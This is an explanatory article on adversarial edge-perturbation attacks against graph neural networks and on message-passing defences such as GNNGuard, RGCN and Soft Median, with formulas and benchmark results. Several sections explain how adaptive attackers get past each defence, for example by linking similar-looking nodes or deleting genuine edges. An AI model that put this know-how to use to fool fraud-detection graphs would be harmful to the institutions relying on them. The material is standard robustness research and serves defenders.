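# Message-passing defences for graph neural networks: designs that limit suspicious edges, and when they fail

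## How edge changes mislead a graph neural network, and how defences are tested

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. The nodes may be papers joined by citations, or bank accounts joined by payments. For each node the model keeps a vector, called the node's representation, and updates it by combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours. This update is called message passing. After two rounds, a node's representation depends on everything within two edges of it, and each further round extends that distance by one edge. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls these networks the default class of model wherever data have relational structure, and surveys uses that include recommendation, drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

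Message passing also lets an attacker influence a node's prediction by adding edges. A fraudster who cannot rewrite an account's history can still send a few payments from it to reputable shops. Each new edge adds a vector to the combination, and a handful of edges is often enough to change the prediction. Message-passing defences change how the vectors are combined. Some give less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, others replace the average with an estimate less sensitive to outliers, and a more recent design gives a node's outgoing links more weight than its incoming ones. The effectiveness of these defences is hard to measure, mostly because it depends on how much the attacker knows about them.

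### Two standard models

The task throughout is node classification. The model gets one graph, a feature vector for every node and the class labels of a few nodes, and predicts the classes of the rest. The feature matrix X has one row per node. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, and its entry (i, j) is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 if not. In an undirected graph A is symmetric, so adding or removing one edge changes two entries. A structural perturbation changes A but not X.

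The usual undefended model is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, defined its layer as

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(Â H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾), where Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2).

Here H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the node representations at layer l, starting from H⁽⁰⁾ = X. Training sets the weight matrix W⁽ˡ⁾, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that turns negative numbers into zero. Adding the identity matrix I gives each node an edge to itself, so that its own representation enters the sum. D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, a node's degree being its number of edges (with the self-edge counted in this formula). For a single node i, multiplying by Â comes to

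Σⱼ hⱼ / √(dᵢ dⱼ), summed over i itself and its neighbours j.

This is roughly an average whose weights depend only on node degrees, regardless of whether neighbour j resembles node i. That does little harm on most benchmark graphs, because linked nodes tend to share a class, a tendency called homophily. The opposite is heterophily. The standard GCN stacks two layers, so a node's prediction depends on its neighbours and their neighbours. A softmax at the end turns the final scores into class probabilities.

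The other model that recurs is APPNP, which Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, built by pulling prediction and message passing apart. An ordinary neural network f first turns each node's features into class scores, H = f(X), without looking at the graph. The scores then spread along the edges:

Z⁽⁰⁾ = H, and Z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α) Â Z⁽ᵗ⁾ + α H,

with a softmax after the last step. The picture behind the formula is a random walk with restarts. A walker sets out from the node, follows an edge at each step with probability 1 − α, and jumps back to the start with probability α. On citation graphs Klicpera and colleagues used α = 0.1 and ten steps. If the steps went on for ever, the scores would settle at α(I − (1 − α)Â)⁻¹H, and ten steps come close to that. With α = 0 accuracy collapsed as they added steps, since a long walk without restarts forgets where it began.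 For robustness the restart has a second use: a share α of the score comes straight from the node's own features at every step, and edge changes cannot touch that share (though they can still affect f if they happen before training).

### Cora-ML and Citeseer

Most of the evidence on defences comes from two small citation graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer. Each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. A node's features record which words occur in the paper's abstract, and its class is the paper's topic. In the versions that Klicpera and colleagues used, Cora-ML has 2,810 papers, 7,981 edges and seven classes, with an average of about 5.7 neighbours per paper. Citeseer has 2,110 papers, 3,668 edges and six classes, with an average of about 3.5 neighbours. With 20 labelled papers per class, GCN classified 83.4% of test papers correctly on Cora-ML and 75.4% on Citeseer, while APPNP reached 85.1%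 and 75.7%. These figures are clean accuracies, which are measured on the unaltered graph, whereas robust accuracy is measured under attack.

Different versions of a dataset can share a name, and their figures are not directly comparable. Kipf and Welling tested on a different graph called Cora, with 2,708 papers, and on a version of Citeseer with 3,327 papers, of which later work usually keeps only the largest connected piece. Most experiments also discard the direction of citations by making A symmetric.

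### A worked example: four genuine neighbours

Suppose each representation is a single number, with positive values meaning one class and negative values the other. The target node, the one whose prediction the attacker wants to change, has four genuine neighbours of value 1. Message passing takes a plain average. The attacker now adds edges to k nodes of value −1, and the average becomes

(4 − k)/(4 + k).

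For k = 0 to 5 this gives 1, 0.6, 0.33, 0.14, 0 and −0.11, so the prediction flips at the fifth edge. Each added edge lowers the value by less than the one before, but the value keeps falling.

Removing a genuine edge lowers the numerator by one, just as adding a hostile edge does, so any five changes flip the sign if at least one is an insertion. Deletions alone cannot flip it, because the genuine neighbours that remain still average 1. Most changes in real attacks are insertions.

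The two standard models differ from the plain average in ways that slightly help the target. If the target's own value is 1 and GCN's self-edge counts it once, the average is (5 − k)/(5 + k), and the attacker needs six edges. One step of APPNP, with α = 0.1 and ignoring self-edges, gives 0.9 times the plain average plus 0.1. This is exactly zero at k = 5, so the attacker again needs six edges.

GCN's degree weights can hurt the target more than the self-edge helps it. A neighbour's weight is proportional to 1/√dⱼ, so neighbours with fewer edges count for more. Suppose each genuine neighbour has eleven edges and each hostile one has two, including the new edge. Self-edges raise these degrees to 12 and 3, so each hostile neighbour weighs twice as much as a genuine one. Three insertions are then enough, leaving out the target's own value.

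### The attacker's problem

In Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, the attack is an optimisation problem under a constraint:

maximise ℓ(f(A′, X; θ), y) over all A′ with ‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ.

A′ is the altered adjacency matrix, θ is the model's trained weights, y is the true classes, and ℓ is a loss that grows as the predictions get worse. The expression ‖A′ − A‖₀ counts the entries that differ between the two matrices. The budget Δ is the number of edges the attacker may change, and it is multiplied by 2 because each undirected edge occupies two entries. For a single target, the natural loss is the negative of the classification margin. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means a wrong prediction. In the worked example, the average serves as the margin.

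Finding the most damaging set of edge changes exactly is infeasible. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, and there are around 8 × 10³⁰ ways to change five of them. Every practical attack is therefore an approximation, and it may do little damage because the approximation is poor.

An evasion attack changes the graph after the model has been trained on the clean one, so θ stays fixed. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so θ is learned from A′ and the attacker has to anticipate how the changes will affect training. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) poisoned Cora-ML by changing up to 25% of its edges. A model with weights from the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. With weights from the poisoned graph, accuracy was only about 50% even on the clean graph, so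 the attack had worked by disrupting training. Poisoning is the more natural threat when training and test nodes are in one graph, as on Cora-ML, while evasion matters most for a model that has to classify nodes it did not see in training.

Attacks also differ in scope. A local attack aims at one target, and its budget is often a share of the target's degree. A global attack aims at the whole test set, and its budget is a share of all edges. On Cora-ML, a global budget of 5% is 399 edges, or one for every seven nodes. A local budget of 100% of the degree allows as many changes as the target has neighbours. In the worked example, that is four edges, which produces an exact tie. So a global attack may lower a model's accuracy by ten points where a local one brings it close to zero, and this difference has little to do with the strength of the defence.

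A direct attack changes edges at the target node, while an indirect attack changes edges at the target's neighbours and relies on message passing to carry the effect to the target.

### How Nettack, Metattack and PGD choose edges

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which attacks one target at a time through a simplified substitute model. The substitute is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function, so its scores are Â²XW. Once training has set W, the target's scores depend on the graph only through the target's row of Â², and the paper derives a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time when an edge flips. Nettack can therefore compute exactly how much each permitted flip would lower the target's margin in the substitute. It makes the best flip, recomputes, and repeats until the budget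 runs out. It skips flips that would noticeably change the graph's degree distribution, and it can alter features as well as edges. The budget in the original tests was the target's degree plus two, which for the target with four neighbours means six edges and an average of −0.2. When Nettack changed both edges and features and the GCN was retrained afterwards, the share of targets classified correctly on Cora-ML fell from 90% to 1%. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes left 61% correct. When Nettack could manipulate only five nodes from the target's neighbourhood, 67% of targets were still classified correctly, so indirect attacks on a GCN are possible but much weaker.

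Metattack, the global poisoning attack of Zügner and Günnemann, treats the adjacency matrix as a training setting, like a learning rate, and computes how a small change in each entry would affect the loss after training. It trains a substitute model for 100 steps of gradient descent and differentiates back through all of them, which gives a "meta-gradient" for every pair of nodes. Each pair's score is its meta-gradient, with the sign reversed if the pair already has an edge. Metattack adds or deletes the edge with the highest score, retrains the substitute from scratch, and repeats. Since the attacker does not know the test labels, it uses the substitute's predictions instead. With 5% of edges changed, GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer. About 80% of the changes on Cora-ML were insertions, mostly between nodes of different classes. This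 pattern does not fully explain the damage, because a comparison method that knew every true label, and at random either linked nodes of different classes or unlinked nodes of the same class, raised the Cora-ML error only to 18.0%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adjusts all possible edge changes together instead of choosing them one at a time. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019), Xu, Chen and colleagues gave each possible change a number between 0 and 1 and used the gradient of the attack loss to update these numbers. After each step, a projection enforces the budget. If the numbers sum to more than Δ, it subtracts the same constant from each and clips the results to between 0 and 1, with the constant chosen to make the total Δ. The attack then uses the final numbers as probabilities to draw 20 random graphs, and keeps the most damaging one that respects the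 budget. Because no change is final until that draw, PGD can reverse an early choice, which a greedy attack cannot. On Cora, with 5% of edges changed and the model fixed, PGD raised GCN's error from 18.2% to 28.0%, compared with 25.2% for a greedy attack. However, the best fractional solution may become a mediocre attack when rounded to whole edges. The number of variables also grows with the square of the number of nodes, so PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers, has 194 million pairs to consider. To handle larger graphs, Geisler and colleagues introduced PR-BCD in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), a variant that works on a random block of pairs at a time. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes how the attack keeps the promising pairs after each round and replaces the rest of the block with new ones.

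The choice of targets affects the reported strength of local attacks almost as much as the algorithm does. Zügner and colleagues chose the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest and twenty at random, and most later papers select targets the same way. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that this method can underrepresent high-degree nodes, which are harder to attack, and so inflates the results. Their selection of 50 nodes includes the ten with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest. Nettack still misled a GCN on about 30% of these targets on Cora in the evasion setting by changing one edge per target. Many nodes have fewer than four neighbours or a small margin before the attack.

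### The baseline that ignores the graph

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a plain neural network that classifies each node from that node's features alone. It does not use A, so no structural perturbation can change its predictions, and its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every budget. The MLP is therefore a natural minimum standard for defended models, since one that scores lower under attack is less accurate than a model that ignores the graph.

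The floor depends on the features and the number of labels. With 20 labels per class, Kipf and Welling measured 55.1% for an MLP and 81.5% for GCN on Cora, and 46.5% and 70.3% on Citeseer. *Harnessing Trust in Directed Graphs* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a different set-up on Cora-ML and reports 73.5% for the MLP and 89.5% for GCN. Under local evasion attacks in which the attacker could not change the target's outgoing links, GCN fell to 66.0% at a budget of 25% of the target's degree, 40.5% at 50% and 12.0% at 100%. The spread on these figures is 6 to 10 points, so GCN's shortfall against the MLP is within the noise at the 25% budget but not at the two larger ones. Real models also fail at smaller budgets than the worked example, where two hostile edges against four genuine ones still leave an average of 0.33, because the attacker in the experiment picks the most damaging nodes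 available and real neighbours seldom agree as closely as four values of 1.

Metattack produced the same reversal on Citeseer. In Zügner and Günnemann's tests, GCN did worse than a logistic regression on the features when the attack changed 5% of edges before training.

A model that falls below the MLP under attack can still be useful, because most nodes may never be attacked. On Cora-ML at the 50% budget, if a share p of nodes is attacked, GCN's expected accuracy is 89.5 − 49p, which stays above the MLP's 73.5 as long as p is below about a third. Someone who expects attacks to be rare and can accept errors on the attacked nodes may reasonably keep the GCN. This argument doesn't justify a defence that falls below the MLP, because the purpose of a defence is to do well on the attacked nodes.

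### Why a failed attack proves little

When an attack barely changes a defended model's accuracy, how strongly that supports the defence depends on what the attacker knew. Ngo and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who see neither the model's parameters nor the labels, from white-box attackers, who see both. Grey-box attackers have the training data and labels but not the model's parameters, so they can train a substitute model. A transfer attack is computed on a substitute, usually an undefended GCN, and then applied to the defended model. An adaptive attack is computed against the defended model itself, using knowledge of how the defence works.

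The worked example shows how much a transfer attack can overstate a defence's robustness. Suppose the model also has a filter that discards any neighbour whose value differs from the target's own value of 1 by more than 1.5. A transfer attack designed for the plain average still links the target to nodes of value −1. The filter removes all of them, so the attack fails at any budget. An attacker who knows the threshold links the target to nodes of value −0.5 instead, which pass the filter. With k such edges, the average is (4 − 0.5k)/(4 + k), which turns negative at the ninth edge. The filter therefore raises the number of edges an attacker needs from five to nine, whereas the transfer attack alone would suggest that no number is enough.

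A model's true robust accuracy at a given budget is its accuracy under the worst perturbation the budget allows. An attack tries only one or a few perturbations, so the accuracy it leaves is an upper bound on the true figure, and a failed attack does not change that bound. Lower bounds come from certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a stated budget changes a prediction. Even an adaptive attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, a hard threshold inside a defence can leave PGD without a usable gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues built adaptive attacks against seven published defences and found that most of the defences improved little or not at all on an undefended GCN.

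Researchers disagree about how much weight transfer attacks deserve. Mujkanovic and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the gold standard, although they grant that a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. Ngo and colleagues test defences in a practical situation where neither side knows the other's method, and they exclude attacks built to circumvent a particular defence. Both are worth measuring, but only the adaptive test addresses the claim that a defence is robust. A transfer test shows how a defence performs against attackers who don't know about it, and it isn't safe to assume they don't once the defence is public.

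## GNNGuard: trusting neighbours that look similar

The filter in the worked example, which discards any neighbour too unlike the target, is a simplified version of a real family of defences. In the attacks of 2018 and 2019, most of the added edges joined nodes with dissimilar features. A defence can therefore compare the features of the two nodes on each edge and give less weight to edges whose nodes differ. GNNGuard makes this comparison inside the network at every round of message passing, while an older design, Jaccard-GCN, makes it once, before training.

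### The pattern in early attacks, and a one-off filter

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined how several attacks changed Cora-ML. The attacks tended to add edges to nodes whose features and class differed from the target's. In one case, Nettack attacked a paper with three neighbours without changing any features. It removed the edge to a neighbour that shared words with the target and added edges to two papers that shared none of the target's recorded words.

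To measure overlap, Wu and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity, which for two papers u and v is

J(u, v) = (number of words in both) / (number of words in at least one).

They first tried a GCN that learns a weight for every edge during training. After a Nettack attack, an ordinary GCN misclassified the target node with 99.8% confidence, while the GCN with learned edge weights classified it correctly with 91.2% confidence. It had learned low weights for most of the edges with a similarity of zero, all of which came from the attack. Deleting such edges before training seemed likely to give much the same benefit without extra parameters, so Jaccard-GCN removes every edge with J = 0 and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest.

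In the 2019 tests, an undefended GCN attacked with Nettack classified only 2.5% of 40 targets correctly on both Cora-ML and Citeseer. With the filter, it classified 60.0% correctly on Cora-ML and 77.5% on Citeseer. Accuracy on the clean graphs changed by at most 0.2 points. Three other attacks gave similar results, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign that the defence works regardless of the attack.

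The tests don't fully support that claim, because none of the four attacks took the filter into account, and one shared word is enough to get an edge past it. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to develop a first working attack that considers only edges the filter lets through. The node pairs it picked shared a class no more often than the pairs in attacks on an undefended GCN, so the filter hardly limited the attacker's choice. A filter strict enough to hinder an attacker could also delete many genuine edges like the one Nettack removed in the example above, which had a similarity of only 0.113.

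### GNNGuard step by step

*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) is designed to be added to any existing message-passing model. At each layer, it recomputes the similarity between neighbouring nodes from their current representations, so the first layer uses raw features and the second uses the first layer's outputs.

For a node u and its neighbour v, with representations h_u and h_v, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

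s_uv = (h_u · h_v) / (‖h_u‖ ‖h_v‖).

With word features, this is the number of shared words divided by the geometric mean of the two papers' word counts. It is 0 for papers with no word in common and 1 for papers with identical words. (Heterophilous graphs need a different measure.)

The next step turns similarities into weights. If n_u is the number of u's neighbours with non-zero similarity, then

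a_uv = (s_uv / Σ_w s_uw) × n_u / (n_u + 1) for each neighbour v, and a_uu = 1 / (n_u + 1) for u itself,

where the sum runs over all neighbours w of u. The weights add up to 1, and the node's own representation gets the same share as an average neighbour. Although s_uv equals s_vu, the two weights a_uv and a_vu generally differ, because each depends on how similar the node's other neighbours are.

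GNNGuard then prunes. It feeds both weights of an edge into a small learned function,

p_uv = sigmoid(c₁ a_uv + c₂ a_vu),

where c₁ and c₂ are trained parameters and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If p_uv is below a threshold, which Zhang and Zitnik set at 0.5, the weight a_uv becomes 0 and v sends nothing to u at that layer.

Pruning many edges at one layer could destabilise training, so the last step carries over part of the previous layer's weights:

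ω_uv⁽ᵏ⁾ = λ ω_uv⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + (1 − λ) â_uv⁽ᵏ⁾.

Here â is the weight after pruning, k is the layer, and λ is a learned number between 0 and 1, fixed at 0 in the first layer. The model multiplies each neighbour's message by ω_uv before combining the messages. These steps take time proportional to the number of edges, so GNNGuard scales about as well as the model it protects.

In the worked example, suppose the target's similarity is 0.4 to each of its four genuine neighbours and 0.1 to each hostile one, and that GNNGuard prunes none of them. A hostile neighbour then has a quarter of the weight of a genuine one. The attacker needs 18 insertions to flip the prediction, compared with six for a plain average that includes the target's own value.

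The code that Zhang and Zitnik released works differently. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, it switches off the learned pruning and drops every edge whose cosine similarity is below 0.1. It also replaces each normalised weight with its exponential, which reduces the relative differences between weights. With four genuine and four hostile neighbours in the example, the normalised weights are 0.2 and 0.05, and their exponentials are 1.22 and 1.05. A genuine neighbour therefore counts for 16% more than a hostile one instead of four times as much, and the attacker again needs six insertions (leaving aside degree weights and the memory step). Most of the released version's protection must therefore come from the 0.1 cut-off, so it resembles Jaccard-GCN more closely than the formulas suggest.

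### RGCN: discounting uncertain neighbours

A year before GNNGuard, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't compare nodes in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their model, RGCN, represents each node as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance for every dimension, instead of a plain vector. They expected hostile edges to raise the variances of the nodes they touch, so the model could pass on less of what those nodes send.

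Let μⱼ be the vector of means for node j and vⱼ the vector of variances. A layer of RGCN computes

μᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ (μⱼ ⊙ aⱼ) / √(dᵢ dⱼ) · W_μ ),

vᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ (vⱼ ⊙ aⱼ ⊙ aⱼ) / (dᵢ dⱼ) · W_v ), where aⱼ = exp(−γ vⱼ).

The sums run over i and its neighbours, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W_μ and W_v are trained weight matrices. Without the factor aⱼ, the first line would be an ordinary GCN layer. The factor shrinks each dimension of a neighbour's message according to that dimension's variance, at a rate set by γ. The second line squares both the factor and the degree weight because multiplying a random variable by a number multiplies its variance by that number squared. After the last layer, the model draws a sample from each node's distribution and turns it into class probabilities. During training, a penalty keeps the first layer's distributions close to a standard Gaussian.

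GNNGuard's weight depends on both the target and its neighbour j, whereas aⱼ depends only on j. Under aⱼ, a typical paper on another topic can therefore have low variance and send its message at nearly full strength, however little it resembles the target. In the first round of message passing, vⱼ comes from j's own features, so changing edges cannot affect it unless the model is retrained on the altered graph.

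The discount also appears to be small. Zhu and colleagues used Nettack to change up to ten edges at each target, retrained the model each time, and plotted the targets' average first-layer variance. The variance rose with the number of changes but stayed between 0.14 and 0.26. With γ = 1, the value they used, these variances correspond to weights of 0.87 and 0.77. Individual dimensions may vary more than the averages, but a drop of this size would not stop many hostile messages.

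### The first tests, in 2019 and 2020

Zhu and colleagues compared RGCN with GCN and with GAT, a model that learns how much attention to give each neighbour. They tested the models against randomly added edges, an evasion attack based on reinforcement learning, and both direct and indirect versions of Nettack. RGCN did better than both other models on all three citation graphs. But the test was mild, because every target had more than ten neighbours and direct Nettack changed at most five edges, less than half the target's degree. Even so, all three models lost accuracy quickly as the number of changed edges grew.

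Zhang and Zitnik set direct Nettack's budget equal to the target's degree and retrained the models on the altered graph. Besides Cora and Citeseer, they used part of ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of computer science papers, and Disease Pathway, a graph of interacting proteins. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN with each defence still classified correctly. RGCN is a separate model, so its column shows the results for RGCN itself.

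| Graph | No defence | Jaccard-GCN | RGCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25.0 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 70.5 |
| Citeseer | 17.5 | 43.5 | 23.0 | 72.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv (part) | 23.5 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 42.5 |
| Disease Pathway | 21.5 | 34.0 | 31.5 | 43.0 |

GNNGuard did best on every graph, though its lead was much smaller on the last two. Zhang and Zitnik write that it restored accuracy to a level comparable to that without an attack, which for GCN was 82.6% on Cora and 72.1% on Citeseer. Those two figures seem to be accuracies over the whole test set, because the paper lists the same numbers beside the results for global attacks. The model had classified all 40 targets correctly before the attack, so accuracy on them should be compared with 100%, and on Citeseer the attack still succeeded against 28% of them. The difference between the two sets of nodes would also explain why one model with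 GNNGuard scores 86.5% on Citeseer under indirect attack but only 72.4% without any attack or defence.

Against Metattack on Cora, GNNGuard helped GCN more as the attack changed more edges. With 5% of edges changed, GCN scored 77.1% alone and 77.6% with GNNGuard. With 25% changed, it scored 53.1% alone and 72.9% with GNNGuard. On clean graphs, GNNGuard lowered GCN's score slightly, by 0.9 points on Cora and 0.5 on Citeseer.

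Zhang and Zitnik also removed parts of the defence to see what each contributed. Under direct Nettack on ogbn-arxiv, GCN scored 42.5% with all of GNNGuard, 40.5% without the memory step, 35.0% without pruning and 23.5% undefended. The 11.5-point gain that remained without pruning may not be due to the similarity weights alone. If the experiments used the released code, whose cut-off at 0.1 is separate from the learned pruning, the version "without pruning" may still have discarded the least similar neighbours.

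In one example from the GNNGuard paper, a model trained on the clean graph correctly classified a paper on peer-to-peer networks, which had four citations, as internet technology. Nettack then added four false citations linking it to very dissimilar papers on artificial intelligence, and the retrained model classified it as artificial intelligence. With GNNGuard, the model again classified it as internet technology, with a confidence of 0.489, close to the original 0.536.

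These attacks were all transferred to GNNGuard from other models, and neither Nettack nor Metattack penalises edges between dissimilar nodes. The experiments therefore show that GNNGuard stops such edges, as it was designed to do.

### How an attacker gets past each defence

An attacker who knows about GNNGuard can look for nodes of another class that resemble the target. Cora-ML has plenty of candidates, because many of its papers look as though they belong to a different topic. In tests by Hou and colleagues, an MLP that used only the papers' words misclassified about a quarter of papers. The released code's cut-off is also easy to meet at the first layer, where two papers with 18 recorded words each pass if they share two.

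Mujkanovic and colleagues observed this adjustment when they designed attacks against GNNGuard. Their strongest attacks linked nodes with very similar features. The linked nodes also belonged to the same class more often than in attacks on GCN, so GNNGuard did prevent the attacker from using some of the most harmful edges. The researchers also tried a plain cosine filter on the full ogbn-arxiv graph of about 169,000 papers. The filter gave some protection against a transfer attack, but under an adaptive attack the filtered GCN did slightly worse than an unfiltered one (in a single run).

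An attacker can also delete genuine edges. Most changes were edge insertions in the attacks on every model that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined, but deletions were disproportionately effective against GNNGuard, and they mattered more in local attacks than in global ones. A similarity test only scores edges that are present, so it can't detect a missing one.

The normalisation step makes this worse. In the worked example, with the weights from Zhang and Zitnik's formulas, an attacker limited to insertions needed 18 hostile neighbours of similarity 0.1. If the attacker instead deletes all four genuine edges and then adds two hostile ones, six changes are enough, the same number as against the plain average. The weights must still add up to 1, so the target and the two hostile neighbours each get a third, and the result is −0.33. The hostile neighbours are no more similar to the target than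 before, but they get more weight because no genuine neighbours remain to take a larger share.

RGCN has no filter, and its formulas are smooth, so an attacker can compute gradients through the whole model and apply PGD directly. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that this was enough for a strong attack.

Some attackers can add whole nodes, such as fake accounts, and choose their features. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) found GNNGuard strong against injection attacks that ignore similarity, because the added nodes differ so much from their new neighbours that even a mild filter can remove all the hostile edges. Later injection attacks therefore try to keep similarities close to those of the clean graph. The attack in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) lowered the similarity of only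 a small number of nodes on a version of Citeseer, from about 0.9 to about 0.7, and the experiments suggest that similarity-based defences are less likely to catch such a shift.

### Transfer and adaptive attacks compared on Cora-ML

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Hou and colleagues compared all three defences. They attacked trained models with PGD, did not let the attacker change the target's out-links, and used 20 random targets in each of ten random splits of the data. The transfer attacks came from a two-layer GCN. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent under transfer attack, then under adaptive attack. The attack budget is given as a share of the target's degree.

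| Model | Clean | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 73.5 | 73.5 / 73.5 | 73.5 / 73.5 | 73.5 / 73.5 |
| GCN | 89.5 | 66.0 / 66.0 | 40.5 / 40.5 | 12.0 / 12.0 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 90.5 | 69.5 / 65.5 | 44.0 / 34.0 | 21.0 / 8.0 |
| RGCN | 88.0 | 72.5 / 66.0 | 44.0 / 36.0 | 17.5 / 7.0 |
| GNNGuard | 90.0 | 87.5 / 75.0 | 82.5 / 61.0 | 75.0 / 28.0 |

Under the transfer attacks, GNNGuard stays at or above the MLP's accuracy even when the attacker may change as many edges as the target has (a budget of 100%). The adaptive attacks lower its accuracy by 12.5 points at the smallest budget and by 47 at the largest, leaving it level with the MLP at 25% and well below it at 50% and 100%.

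GNNGuard still beats the undefended GCN by 9 to 20.5 points under adaptive attack at these budgets, so the defence has some effect. Jaccard-GCN and RGCN have no detectable effect under adaptive attack. Both are within half a point of GCN at the 25% budget and a few points below it at the larger budgets, and these differences are within the spread of the results. Their gains under transfer attack are also mostly small.

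GNNGuard looks worse at smaller budgets. At 5% of the degree, Hou and colleagues report 77.0% for GNNGuard under adaptive attack and 87.5% for GCN, and GNNGuard only overtakes GCN between 20% and 25%. This is hard to interpret, because 5% of the degree is less than one edge for any target with fewer than 20 edges.

On Citeseer, GNNGuard scored below the MLP's 49.0% even under transfer attack, with 33.0% at the 50% budget and 31.5% at 100%. Adaptive attacks lowered its scores to 18.0% and 8.5%. In 2020, Citeseer had given GNNGuard its highest score on any graph tested against direct Nettack, although that test used poisoning and a different choice of targets.

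The rule protecting out-links may also have helped GNNGuard, because it stopped the attacker from deleting the target's own citations, and deletion is one of the more effective ways to attack this defence. Without the rule, the adaptive scores might have been lower still. The rule did not make added edges less harmful, because GNNGuard ignores the direction of edges, so a new in-link harms the target as much as an edge in both directions would.

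## Soft Median: replacing the average with a robust estimate

GNNGuard compares each neighbour with the target, so an attacker can evade it by finding hostile nodes that resemble the target. A robust average compares the neighbours with one another and gives little weight to any that lie far from the rest. It doesn't depend on guessing which edges an attacker will pick. The protection should last as long as genuine neighbours outnumber false ones. Soft Medoid (2020) and its successor Soft Median (2021), which needs less computation, both use this idea in a graph neural network.

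### The breakdown point

In robust statistics, the breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean of n numbers has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one sufficiently extreme value can move it any distance, while the median has a breakdown point of about one half.

Suppose the target has four genuine neighbours with value 1. If an attacker adds three neighbours with value −1, the median of the seven values is still 1, while the average drops to 0.14. A fourth added neighbour brings both to 0, and a fifth brings the median to −1 and the average to −0.11. The median therefore keeps its original value for longer, but it turns negative at the same added edge as the average and moves much further when it does.

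The median's advantage is clearer when a false neighbour's value is larger in magnitude than the genuine ones. A single neighbour of value −5 lowers the average to −0.2, while the median stays at 1. This can happen in practice because the values of representations inside a network have no fixed range. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) plots the messages that one node received during a Nettack attack. Once about a quarter of them came from false edges, the GCN's combined output lay outside the region spanned by the genuine messages.

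### Soft Medoid

Messages in a network are vectors, which have no natural order and so no obvious median. One substitute is the medoid, the input with the smallest total distance to the others. But a network learns by gradient descent, and choosing a single input passes a gradient back only to that input. Small changes to the others have no effect until they change which input is chosen. Geisler and colleagues also tried several established robust estimators. Some were too slow to run at every round of message passing, and some designed for high dimensions failed to filter out many false edges, perhaps because a node has so few neighbours.

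Their solution, Soft Medoid, is a weighted average in which central inputs count for more:

Σᵢ sᵢ xᵢ, with sᵢ proportional to exp(−(1/T) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖).

The weights sᵢ add up to 1, and T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the medoid, and as T grows without limit, the formula becomes the plain mean.

Geisler and colleagues proved that such a mixture keeps the median's breakdown point at any finite temperature, even though every input has some weight. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that g genuine inputs all lie at one point and h false ones all lie at another, a distance p away. The distances from a genuine input to the others sum to hp, and those from a false input sum to gp, so a false input has exp(−(g − h)p/T) times the weight of a genuine one. If g is larger than h, this factor shrinks exponentially as p grows. If an attacker moves the false inputs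 further out, their weight therefore falls faster than their distance rises, and in the limit they have no effect.

Soft Medoid trains better than the hard medoid. On Cora-ML, a network using Soft Medoid at T = 1 classified 82.3% of papers correctly on the clean graph, compared with 72.4% for one using the hard medoid. But Soft Medoid is much slower than a standard GCN because it compares every pair of inputs. For a node with 64 neighbours, that means computing 2,016 distances in each layer. An epoch of training on Cora-ML took 211 milliseconds, compared with 7 for a GCN.

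### Soft Median

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* replaced the pairwise comparisons with a single reference point. The first step is to take the ordinary median in each dimension separately, which gives a vector x̄. The weights then depend on each input's distance from x̄:

Σᵢ sᵢ xᵢ, with sᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x̄ − xᵢ‖ / (T√d)),

where d is the number of dimensions. A node with 64 neighbours now needs 64 distances, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of neighbours and not to its square. The breakdown point is the same as before. While fewer than half the inputs are false, x̄ cannot leave the range of the genuine values, and an input far from x̄ has almost no weight.

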